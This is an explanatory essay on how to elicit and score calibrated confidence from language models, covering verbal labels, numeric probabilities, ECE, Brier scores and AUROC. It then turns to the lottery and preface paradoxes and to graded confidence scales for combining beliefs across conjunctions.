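# Graded confidence labels and numeric probabilities as ways to elicit calibrated confidence from AI systems

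## Three ways to state confidence, and how each is tested

Confidence elicitation means getting an AI system to indicate how likely its answer is to be right. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones, so users need another way to tell which answers to check.

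An AI system can state its confidence in a claim, such as that osmium is denser than gold, in three ways. With a binary belief, it accepts the claim, rejects it or suspends judgement, without degrees. A graded label places the claim on a short ordered scale of words or integers, for instance at "likely" on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.6. Labels are appealing because people already talk that way and a five-point scale doesn't imply precision that nobody has. It is less clear whether labels can replace numeric probabilities.

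### Asking a model, and reading its probabilities

The simplest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask. The label or number it writes in reply is its stated confidence, which much of the literature calls verbalized confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried several versions of the request in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Depending on the version, the model gave a probability with its answer, gave the probability in a second round, or chose from a list of expressions that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

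In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask models about the same cases in different formats. One case concerns whether a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure has chronic kidney disease. One prompt asks for a probability between 0 and 1. Another offers five options, from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely". A third asks only whether to screen him. That decision doesn't directly reveal a yes-or-no belief, because it can make sense to screen a patient who is probably healthy. BSDetector, a method that Wang and Zhang (2026) describe in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, asks about belief more directly. It has the model judge its own answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and scores those replies 1, 0 and 0.5.

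At each step, a model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The token probability of an answer is the probability this distribution assigns to the answer's tokens. Measuring it requires no extra question to the model, but it does require access to the distribution, which many commercial services withhold. If an answer has several tokens, their probabilities are multiplied, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.36. Because multiplying makes longer answers look less likely, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.6. A stated confidence is also text, so it has its own token probability. For example, a model can write "0.9" when its distribution gives that string a probability of only 0.5.

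Stated confidence and token probability can differ widely. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability on the same items, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Findings differ on which measure is more reliable. For several chat models, Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, which they estimated from repeated samples. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found the reverse on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, where token probabilities performed best and stated numbers worst.

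Part of the disagreement may come from how token probability is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Under each of their two main measures, this change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was the better signal in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. So a claim that token probabilities beat stated confidence means little unless we know which prompt preceded the answer.

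### Ten claims and three scores

Suppose a model has stated its confidence in ten claims and someone has looked up the answers. The claims below are real, but the confidences are invented. "Stated" gives the model's confidence in numbers, and "Label" gives the same confidence in words. "Flat" and "Inflated" are two alternative reports on the same claims.

| Claim | True? | Label | Stated | Flat | Inflated |
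|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | yes | very likely | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun | yes | very likely | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| The Danube flows through Vienna | yes | very likely | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Lake Superior is the deepest lake in the world | no | very likely | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Uruguay borders Brazil | yes | likely | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
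| Osmium is denser than gold | yes | likely | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Lisbon lies further north than Rome | no | likely | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Reno lies further west than Los Angeles | yes | unlikely | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Kilimanjaro stands in Kenya | no | unlikely | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Venus has two moons | no | unlikely | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims at that confidence that are true. In the "Stated" column, 75% of the claims at 0.9 are true, 67% of those at 0.6 and 33% of those at 0.2. On these claims, the model is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.2. Calibration is a property of groups of claims, so no single outcome can show that 0.6 was the wrong number. The groups here are also far too small to judge the model's calibration. A perfectly calibrated speaker who gives 0.9 confidence to each of four unrelated claims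 will get at least one wrong about a third of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the comparison into one figure. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |share true in group − mean confidence in group|

For the "Stated" column this gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.12. Researchers usually group answers into equal-width bins instead of by exact value, and the choice affects the result. The "Inflated" column scores 0.39 if 0.95 and 0.99 are separate groups and 0.37 if they share a bin. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) criticizes papers for rarely justifying their binning. It also reviews the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration results in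 any of them.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), averaged over claims, so it doesn't require grouping them. The model's true claim about Canberra scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, its false claim about Lake Superior scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and the average over the ten claims is 0.224. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the actual probability.

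Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Six true and four false claims make 24 pairs. In the "Stated" column, the true claim has higher confidence in 13 pairs, the two tie in 7, and the false claim has higher confidence in 4, so AUROC is (13 + 3.5) ÷ 24 = 0.69.

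| Report | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.12 | 0.224 | 0.69 |
| Flat | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.39 | 0.361 | 1.00 |

The flat report gives every claim the base rate, which is the share of claims that are true. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling true claims from false ones, since it gives the claims about Canberra and the moons of Venus the same 0.6. Statisticians have long known this, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) dates the distinction between calibration and what DeGroot and Fienberg called "refinement" to 1983. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the calibration is perfect only over the whole set. On each of the four false claims, the flat report is off by 0.6.

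The inflated report has the opposite fault. A threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 separates its true claims from its false ones without error, but a reader who takes 0.95 at face value will believe four false claims. It has the worst Brier score of the three reports. It is still better than the flat report for anyone who can collect outcomes and relabel the numbers, because relabelling can correct its probabilities but can't separate true claims from false ones in the flat report.

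A decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows both faults inside the Brier score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the base rate, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 here). Reliability − resolution + uncertainty is 0.016 − 0.032 + 0.240 for the "Stated" column, 0 − 0 + 0.240 for the flat report, and 0.361 − 0.240 + 0.240 for the inflated report.

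This problem also occurs in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared confidence stated on a five-label scale with agreement among ten sampled answers, using 842 questions of which the models got 28% right. Once converted to probabilities and recalibrated, the labels had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The label-based confidence looked calibrated because it stayed close to the base rate, never rising above 0.5 in nine of the ten groups of questions. Anyone who looked only at ECE would have chosen the less informative signal. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, but ECE can mislead in this way at any model size.

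### Giving a word a probability

The "Label" column has the same AUROC as the numbers, 0.69, because AUROC uses only the order of the confidence ratings. It has no ECE or Brier score because both require probabilities. The word "unlikely" doesn't specify a probability to compare with a 33% success rate, so a label has no calibration until someone gives it a probability.

Labels can be given numeric meanings in two ways. One is to fix the meanings in advance. Tian and colleagues took values for their expressions from a survey of 123 people. In one of their prompts, Smolin and Wilder put the ranges in the options themselves, so that the top option for kidney disease read "29.72% or higher". The other way is to use the accuracy observed for each label. In the table, "very likely" would then mean 0.75, "likely" 0.67 and "unlikely" 0.33. With these values, ECE falls to zero and the Brier score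 improves to 0.208, while AUROC does not change.

The zero calibration error is not evidence of good calibration if the same claims were used both to set the labels' meanings and to test them. Ghosh and colleagues initially scored each chosen label by its observed accuracy in their own data, which was circular, so they replaced that score with a fixed mapping. Tian and colleagues avoided the problem by computing the accuracies on a separate set of questions.

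The two methods also measure different things. Giving each label a fixed probability tests both the model and the chosen probabilities, so a bad score may be due to a poor choice of probabilities. Converting each label to its observed accuracy can make the labels useful to a program that has the conversion table, but it doesn't help a reader who sees "unlikely" and thinks of 10%.

### Whether a model has a credence to state

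Researchers can score a model's stated confidence without taking a view on what underlies it, but they often also write that the model *has* a credence, which its statement reports well or badly. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make three claims about this way of talking.

Their semantic claim is that researchers generally use "credence" literally. Many want honest models and worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes no sense if "credence" is shorthand for any useful number.

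The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, meaning internal states that help cause behaviour as human degrees of belief do, but that the evidence is inconclusive. A small classifier can use a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence is true, so that activity contains some information about truth. That information alone does not amount to a state that attaches a degree of confidence to a proposition.

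Keeling and Street's epistemic claim bears most directly on formats. Even if credences exist, the methods used may fail to measure them. A stated confidence is randomly sampled from possible tokens, so another run might have produced a different number. Keeling and Street also find no rule for converting token probabilities, which apply to strings, into credences, which apply to propositions. Equating the credence with the probability of "Yes" ignores other affirmative answers, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Dividing the total probability of affirmative words by the total for affirmative and negative words is better, but it leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability on "Yes" with 12% on "probably", so graded labels prevent the conversion from token probabilities to a credence.

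The argument from random draws seems the weaker of the two, since a noisy instrument can still be good if the noise is small.

 

Experiments can show how large the noise is in practice, and the results depend on the model. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same small models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, and for a choice to answer or pass, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Under that scoring, answering scores better on average than passing when the chance of being right is above two thirds. The three responses should therefore rise and fall together, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to pass. Even when a model's stated confidence was 90 or more, it passed 27% of the time.

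Smolin and Wilder found much more consistent responses in more capable models. For each case they collected 16 responses: a probability, two five-way judgements and 13 decisions. They then tested whether a single hidden number between 0 and 1, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the others. Using this number, they could rank the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models. For the best of these, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse.

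None of this proves that a model has credences in Keeling and Street's sense, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that it does. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Prediction of behaviour is mainly evidence of coherence, but it does give a practical reason to take a capable model's stated confidence seriously, and to distrust a small model's until it has held up under a change of format.

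### What a format has to do

A confidence scale needs enough levels to express the distinctions a model can make. If a model can distinguish its 0.95 claims from its 0.99 claims, as in the "Inflated" column, a scale whose top label covers both loses that information. The extra levels of a hundred-point scale don't help if the model writes only a few round numbers.

Readers also have to understand a hedge. Terranova and colleagues had up to ten native speakers of each language mark the lowest and highest confidence that a model's wording seemed to express. The English intervals were 0.23 wide on average, so readers take a hedge to mean a range of confidence rather than a single value.

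Confidence also has to combine across claims, because most useful answers contain more than one. If claims are independent and each has probability 0.9, two are both true with probability 0.81, and ten are all true with probability 0.35. Labels such as "very likely" have no built-in rule for combining them.

Finally, someone other than the model has to be able to check the stated confidence. This requires claims with known outcomes, enough of them at each level of the scale, and, for labels, a probability assigned to each label independently of the claims being tested.

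## Why yes-or-no belief fails for long conjunctions

Most people take for granted that yes-or-no beliefs combine. If you believe that you have a free afternoon tomorrow, and you believe that the weather will be good, you seem bound to believe both together. Kowalewska (2021), in *Reasoning Without the Conjunction Closure*, imagines someone who agrees to go for a walk if both conditions hold and believes each of them, but still won't set a day because they never said that both are true. This refusal sounds absurd with two conditions but would be quite sensible with fifty, and philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about how to handle that difference.

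### Three principles in conflict

The rule behind the walk is conjunction closure: whoever rationally believes each of several claims should believe them all together.

A second principle, the Lockean thesis, is that it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to have a credence in it above some threshold. The name comes from Foley, who found hints of the idea in John Locke and defends it in *Beliefs, Degrees of Belief, and the Lockean Thesis* (2009). Silva notes in *The Lockean Thesis* that philosophers place the threshold between 0.5 and 1 but disagree about where.

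The last principle is that it is never rational to believe both a claim and its negation. Together, the three principles produce contradictions, even though each seems plausible on its own.

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. An example is a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, where the threshold for belief is 0.99.

1. Ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999. That is above the threshold, so it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose.
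2. The same reasoning applies to each of the other 999 tickets.
3. By conjunction closure, it is rational to believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
4. You know that one ticket will win, so it is also rational to believe that not all of them will lose.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give you a belief and its negation.

Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a bigger lottery brings the problem back. At a threshold of 0.9999, 20,000 tickets are enough. Only a threshold of 1 avoids the problem, but Dietrich (2022) points out in *Categorical Versus Graded Beliefs* that people would believe hardly anything if belief required complete certainty.

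David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox involves a book instead of a game of chance. The book's author has checked every claim in it and believes each one. By closure, the author should believe that the book contains no errors. But authors know that they make mistakes, and often apologize in the preface for the errors that must remain. Suppose the book makes 50 independent claims, the author's credence in each is 0.95, and the threshold for belief is 0.9. The probability that all 50 are true is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.923, which is also above the threshold. By the Lockean thesis, the author should therefore believe each claim and also believe that at least one is false, even though closure requires believing that they are all true.

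Three independent claims at 0.95 are all true with probability 0.857, which is already below the threshold, and a conjunction of fourteen or more such claims is more likely false than true. If all the claims came from one archive and were either all true or all false, their conjunction would still have probability 0.95.

In the lottery paradox, a ticket holder has the same statistical evidence about every ticket, while in the preface paradox, an author has separate evidence for each claim. Several proposals that handle the lottery well have difficulty with the preface.

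### Keeping closure

Most philosophers keep closure. Kowalewska lists John Pollock, Martin Smith and Hannes Leitgeb among them. They usually do this by denying that high credence is enough for belief, which is one half of the Lockean thesis.

The best argument for this is that bare statistics seem to be the wrong kind of support for a belief. Before the result is out, a ticket holder can be extremely confident of having lost and still not be justified in believing it outright. Smith requires evidence that makes the truth of a claim the normal outcome and not just a likely one. On that view, nobody should believe that any particular ticket will lose, so the lottery paradox does not arise. Silva adds that merely statistical evidence is a problem for the Lockean thesis whether or not we keep closure, so those who drop closure still have to answer it.

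It doesn't help with the preface paradox, though. The author's evidence for each claim is not merely statistical, so the author can still believe each one, and closure then requires believing a conjunction with a probability of 0.077. Alex Worsnip has pointed out that this means giving up even the weakest rule linking belief to credence, that you shouldn't believe something you consider less likely than its negation. The alternative is that the author shouldn't believe the individual claims. Foley replies that this leads to scepticism about nearly everything, since any large set of ordinary beliefs becomes a preface case once we add the belief that at least one of them is false.

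Gilbert Harman tried to stop the lottery argument earlier, at the step from the first ticket to the rest. He held that once you conclude ticket 1 will lose, you should treat that as evidence, which raises each remaining ticket's chance of winning. As you rule out more tickets, you eventually reach one that is no longer likely to lose. Logins, in *Two-State Solution to the Lottery Paradox*, objects that on this view you could work out by reasoning alone which ticket in a fair lottery has the best chance of winning.

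Other philosophers make belief depend on context. They say you may believe each claim while you consider it alone, but should stop believing some of them when you consider them all together. Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco defend a version in which believing something means giving it credence 1, but only within a context where certain doubts are set aside. This view is attractive because closure always holds within any one context. It also fits how authors behave, since they assert each claim flatly on its own page and hedge only about the whole book.

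Julia Staffel and Gerhard Schurz object that a person can then lose a belief for no good reason. A historian who believes that a treaty was signed in 1648 would have to drop that belief when asked to consider it alongside 49 claims about other subjects, none of which bears on the date. I find it hard to see how that could be rational.

### Dropping closure

Kyburg gave up closure, and so did Foley, David Christensen and James Hawthorne. They argue that belief doesn't require certainty, so every belief carries some risk of error, and a conjunction accumulates the risks of all its parts. Kowalewska compares this with a software fault in an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia in 1991. Every tenth of a second, its clock gained a negligible error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours the total error was 0.34 seconds, enough to misplace an incoming missile by half a kilometre,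 and 28 people died.

Foley compares belief to a bet. You know that nine of ten cups cover a pea. For each cup you may bet "pea", bet "no pea" or decline, and you win a dollar if you are right and lose a dollar if you are wrong. The best strategy is to bet "pea" on all ten, even though you know that one bet will lose, because you will finish eight dollars ahead. With beliefs, you have a similarly short list of options: believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement. A set of beliefs that cannot all be true may therefore still be the best set available.

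Critics answer that this allows people to hold inconsistent beliefs, which is normally a clear sign of irrationality. However, *The Lockean Thesis and the Logic of Belief* (Hawthorne, 2009) shows that the Lockean thesis limits this inconsistency. If ten beliefs cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possible case, so their probabilities add up to at most 9 and cannot all exceed 0.9. With a threshold just above 0.9, someone who writes a nine-page book therefore cannot rationally believe that each page is free of errors and also that some page contains one, since those are ten beliefs that cannot all be true. For a book of ten pages or more, that combination can be rational. In general, the higher the threshold, the larger an inconsistent set of beliefs must be before someone can rationally hold all of them.

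The more common objection is that reasoning would become impossible, because someone could believe A, believe B, believe that A and B together imply C, and rationally refuse to believe C. Foley replies that we deduce from assumptions, which we need not believe, and that a deduction leaves open whether to accept the conclusion or abandon a premise. Kowalewska doubts that this helps, because belief would then have little role, and whatever attitude replaced it in reasoning might face the same paradoxes.

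Kowalewska's own reply is simpler and, I think, better.

Someone who gives up closure as a universal rule can still believe some conjunctions. Ten independent claims at 0.99 are all true with probability 0.90, and it may well be rational to believe their conjunction. Fifty such claims at 0.9 are all true with probability 0.005, and a rule should not recommend believing that conjunction. Most everyday arguments have few premises, so closure usually gives acceptable results, which would explain why it seems obvious.

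A related worry is that, if inconsistent beliefs can be rational, a person could admit that an argument reducing their position to absurdity is valid and still not change their mind. Foley answers that the force of such an argument depends on how many premises it has and how closely they are related. If it has only a few premises and one is weak, it gives very strong reason to reject the weak one. If it has hundreds of strong, unrelated premises, it shows that at least one is false but gives little reason to doubt any particular one.

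### Comparing confidence without numbers

Without closure, people need another way to decide which conjunctions to believe. Multiplying probabilities would work, but people rarely have numerical credences. Hawthorne therefore starts from comparisons, such as being at least as confident that the train will be late as that it will rain.

Comparisons of confidence must be transitive, so anyone at least as confident of A as of B, and of B as of C, must be at least as confident of A as of C. If two claims are both incompatible with a third, adding the third as an alternative to each must not change how they compare. Some pairs of claims may have no definite ranking, provided that the gaps could in principle be filled without breaking these rules. If you believe B and are at least as confident of A as of B, you should also believe A, so belief has a threshold of confidence that needs no numeric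 value.

Hawthorne proves that at least one probability function fits any set of comparisons that meets these conditions. Usually many functions fit, which is how the theory represents vague confidence. We can also infer a person's threshold for belief from how they handle prefaces and lotteries, even if they have never named a number. Suppose someone never holds ten beliefs while certain that they cannot all be true, but, given any eleven tickets of which at most one can win, always believes of some particular ticket that it will lose. In a probability model, that person's threshold lies between 9/10 and 10/11.

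Kowalewska objects that long conjunctions are hard to compare directly. To compare two conjunctions of ten claims each, most people would first have to estimate their confidence in each conjunction separately, which brings back the calculation. Similarly, if you are paid with a jar of cents, you can tell that it holds enough if it is obviously bigger than a jar you accepted earlier. If the two jars are about the same size, you have to count the coins.

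This objection applies to the method as a guide for people and leaves the logic intact. Hawthorne can say that the ranking of two such conjunctions is indefinite, but then the theory does not rank them in the close cases, where people most need a ranking. *Comparative Learning* (Eva 2023) extends the approach in another direction, examining a rule for revising comparisons when new evidence arrives.

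### A theorem about any link between belief and credence

One might still hope to keep closure by finding a cleverer link than a threshold. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that a wide class of links must fail. As Dietrich explains the theorem, no relation between yes-or-no beliefs and credences can meet all six of these conditions:

1. The beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them.
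2. The credences obey the laws of probability.
3. Any credences that obey those laws are compatible with at least one set of beliefs.
4. A claim with credence 1 is believed.
5. At least sometimes, the credences require belief in a claim that is less than certain.
6. Whether the credences require belief in a claim depends only on the credence in that claim.

The last condition is locality. If your credences require you to believe that it will rain, a change in your credence about something else cannot remove that requirement as long as your credence in rain stays the same. The Lockean thesis is local in this sense, but so are many other links between credence and belief. The first version of the theorem, from 2018, covered only rules by which credences completely determine beliefs. The 2021 version also covers much looser relations that leave most beliefs optional. The theorem requires claims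 with enough logical connections between them, which conjunctions supply.

Dietrich considers most of the conditions inescapable but sees two ways to avoid the contradiction. The first is to drop locality. Leitgeb's theory and another by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly do this by making belief in a claim depend on credences in other claims as well. This invites a version of the complaint against context, because a belief can come and go while the credence in it stays fixed. The second, more radical option is to replace probabilities with a different measure of confidence, such as Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, in which a conjunction of believed claims is as firm as its weakest member. This preserves closure, but fifty shaky claims are then no shakier together than the shakiest one alone, so the graded beliefs don't reflect the accumulated risk either.

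Foley and Hawthorne take a third way out by rejecting the part of condition 1 that requires belief in everything that follows from one's beliefs. That is the natural requirement to drop for anyone persuaded by the probability calculation in the preface paradox.

### Two states called "confident"

Logins argues that "belief" can mean either being somewhat confident or being maximally confident, and that the lottery paradox arises only when we treat these two states as one.

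The evidence comes from the grammar of adjectives. "Tall" has no endpoint, which is why "completely tall" sounds wrong. "Pure" has a maximum, so "completely pure" sounds fine but "somewhat pure" is odd. Both adverbs work with "confident", which suggests that it has a minimum and a maximum, as "transparent" does. A lightly tinted car window is transparent by the minimal standard but not by the maximal one.

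Only maximal confidence is closed under conjunction. If you are justified in being maximally confident that John is in Paris, and likewise that Mary is, you are justified in being maximally confident that both are. But statistics alone never justify maximal confidence that a ticket will lose, so the lottery paradox doesn't arise for maximal confidence. You can be justified in being somewhat confident of each ticket that it will lose, or of each invited friend that they will come to your party, without being justified in being somewhat confident that all of them will. Similarly, someone whose little brother is missing can reasonably worry that he took one road and worry that he took the other, without worrying that he took both.

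The proposal explains why closure and the Lockean thesis both seem right, since each holds for one of the states. It explains less about ordinary beliefs. An author who is 0.95 confident of each claim in a book is not maximally confident of any of them, so closure fails for the book, as Foley says. Being somewhat confident can mean anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty, so knowing that someone is somewhat confident of each of fifty claims tells us almost nothing about whether all fifty are true.

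### Between a yes and a number

Foley argues against giving up yes-or-no belief and working with credences alone. If everyone qualified every statement with an exact degree of confidence, listeners would soon be overwhelmed. Probabilities also rest on yes-or-no beliefs. For example, a card player who puts the chance of a heart at 0.25 assumes the deck is standard. Some institutions also have good reason to refuse degrees of confidence. Juries cannot return a verdict of "almost certainly guilty" or "more likely than not to be guilty", and Foley thinks that a system which let them, and adjusted the punishment to match, would punish more innocent people.

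A yes-or-no answer leaves out how confident someone is in each claim, which is needed to judge a long conjunction. If the threshold for belief is 0.9, claims at 0.95 and 0.999 both get a yes. Fifty independent claims at 0.95 have a 0.077 probability of all being true, while fifty at 0.999 have a 0.951 probability. Someone who has only the fifty yeses cannot tell which case it is.

Exact credences preserve the difference, but they require people to put a number on each claim and multiply, and Kowalewska observes that people normally don't even try to do this. Kowalewska instead proposes a short scale of confidence levels, with enough grades to show risk building up but few enough that people could combine them by simple rules.

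## Rules for combining labels, and where rounding breaks them

Kowalewska would weigh the jar of cents instead of counting the coins. A kitchen scale gives a rough total, and a better scale gives a more accurate one. For beliefs, the scale is a short list of confidence levels, each standing for one probability. A few simple rules then determine which conjunctions to believe.

### Seven levels and two rules

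Kowalewska's main example has seven levels.

| Level | Stands for | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| certain | 1 | 1 only |
| almost certain | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 |
| quite confident | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| no clue | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| quite confident that not | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| almost certain that not | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| certain that not | 0 | 0 only |

A credence rounds to the nearest of the five middle levels, so 0.97 and 0.85 both become "almost certain". No credence rounds to 1 or 0, because Kowalewska reserves those values for logical truths and falsehoods. Letters or integers would work as well as these names for labeling the levels.

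A person should believe the claims whose confidence level is above a threshold. If the threshold is "no clue", they should believe claims labeled "quite confident" or higher. Since "quite confident" begins at 0.6, rounding in effect raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6.

For a conjunction of independent claims, multiply the probabilities that the levels stand for and see where the product falls. The conjunction lies above the threshold if

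p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ > ½ (t + t⁺)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the claims' levels, t is the probability of the threshold level and t⁺ is that of the next level up. The right-hand side is the border between those two levels. For a threshold of 0.5 it is ½ (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.6.

Few combinations pass this test, so people can learn them instead of multiplying. Four "almost certain" claims pass, because 0.9⁴ is 0.656, but five fail at 0.590. One "almost certain" claim and one "quite confident" claim pass at 0.63. Another "almost certain" claim would bring that down to 0.567, and two "quite confident" claims reach only 0.49. The result is two rules. Apart from any number of "certain" claims, a conjunction worth believing contains

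- at most four "almost certain" claims, or
- at most one "almost certain" claim and one "quite confident" claim.

These rules explain the conversation about the walk. Someone who is "almost certain" of a free afternoon and of good weather should agree to a day, but someone who is only "quite confident" of each can reasonably hold off.

Repeating the test with other thresholds gives the confidence level of the conjunction. Two "almost certain" claims are still "almost certain" together (0.81), three or four are "quite confident", and five to eight are "no clue".

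Finer scales need more rules. Kowalewska counts 6 for a scale of 11 levels and 18 for a scale of 15, and thinks people could learn to recognize the common patterns. Learning 6 rules seems manageable, but 18 is a lot to memorize to avoid multiplying two numbers.

### How well the levels imitate multiplication

Kowalewska tested the method in a simulation. The program drew a million numbers evenly from 0.5 to 1 as the probabilities of independent claims that someone believes, and formed 10,000 random conjunctions of two to four claims. For each conjunction, it multiplied the exact probabilities and checked whether the product exceeded 0.5. It then rounded each claim's probability to its level, multiplied the rounded values, rounded the product and compared the result with the threshold level. The method counted as accurate when both calculations gave the same answer.

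| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction closure | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 7 levels | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 15 levels | 0.93 | 0.997 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of conjunctions classed as believed whose true probability was above 0.5, and recall is the share of conjunctions with a true probability above 0.5 that the method classed as believed. Accuracy was about 90% with 9 levels, 98% with 51 and 99.9% with 1,001.

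Closure is an easy baseline for the seven levels to beat. It recommends believing every conjunction, so it is right only when the product exceeds 0.5. In these draws, that happens for 61% of pairs, 27% of triples and 9% of sets of four, or 32% overall. Never believing a conjunction would be right 68% of the time. The seven levels beat that baseline too, and nearly all their errors are failures to believe conjunctions that deserve belief. They miss 41% of such conjunctions, partly because their effective threshold is 0.6.

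Closure does badly here because many of the simulated beliefs are weak. If every claim had a probability of at least 0.9, even four of them would all be true with a probability of at least 0.656, and closure and the seven levels would both be right every time. Kowalewska also reports that accuracy falls for longer conjunctions and that higher thresholds need more levels to do equally well. The simulation assumes independence and correct probabilities, so it shows how closely using the levels approximates multiplication, not how often the resulting beliefs would be true.

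### Five levels

Kowalewska remarks that a five-level version resembles "a slightly enhanced theory of binary beliefs". The five levels are "certainly false", "considered false", "undecided", "considered true" and "certainly true".

The arithmetic supports this remark. With 0 and 1 again reserved for the extreme levels, the three middle levels each cover a third of the range and are represented by their midpoints, 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. "Considered true" begins at 2/3. Two such claims have a product of 25/36, or 0.694, so their conjunction is still "considered true". Three have a product of 125/216, or 0.579, which is "undecided". The conjunction stays "undecided" up to six claims and becomes "considered false" at seven. The only rule this leaves for belief is that a conjunction of "considered true" claims can be believed if it contains at most two of them.

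Doubt accumulates under this rule, as it should, but the rule is crude. Following it would mean believing the conjunction of two claims at 0.7, which has probability 0.49, but suspending judgement on the conjunction of three claims at 0.99, which has probability 0.97.

A five-point scale doesn't have to reserve its ends, though. Smolin and Wilder offered language models five options from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely", which could stand for 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Those are the five middle levels of Kowalewska's larger scale, so the two rules above would apply to them. Four "very likely" claims would together be "likely", and five would be in the middle.

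### Rounding after every step

Kowalewska rounds the product only after multiplying the whole list. Rounding after each multiplication would ruin the method. Two "almost certain" claims give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which rounds to 0.9, and the same happens with each claim added. Ten "almost certain" claims would therefore stay "almost certain", although 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. For this label, rounding at each step restores conjunction closure, which the levels were supposed to replace.

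A finer scale doesn't solve the problem. If a scale has m middle levels of equal width, the highest of them begins at 1 − 1/m and stands for 1 − 1/(2m). Two claims at that level have the product

(1 − 1/(2m))² = 1 − 1/m + 1/(4m²)

which is always slightly above the point where the level begins, so it always rounds back. On a scale of 51 levels, the highest level below certainty stands for about 0.99. A hundred such claims are all true with probability 0.36 if they are independent, but stepwise rounding leaves the conjunction at 0.99.

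Rounding after each step also makes the result depend on the order in which you combine the claims. Suppose you have two "no clue" claims (0.5 each) and one "quite confident" claim (0.7). If you combine the two "no clue" claims first, you get 0.25, which rounds to 0.3, and then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which rounds to 0.3, or "quite confident that not". If you start with one "no clue" claim and the "quite confident" claim, you get 0.35, which rounds to 0.3, and then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which rounds to 0.1, or "almost certain that not".

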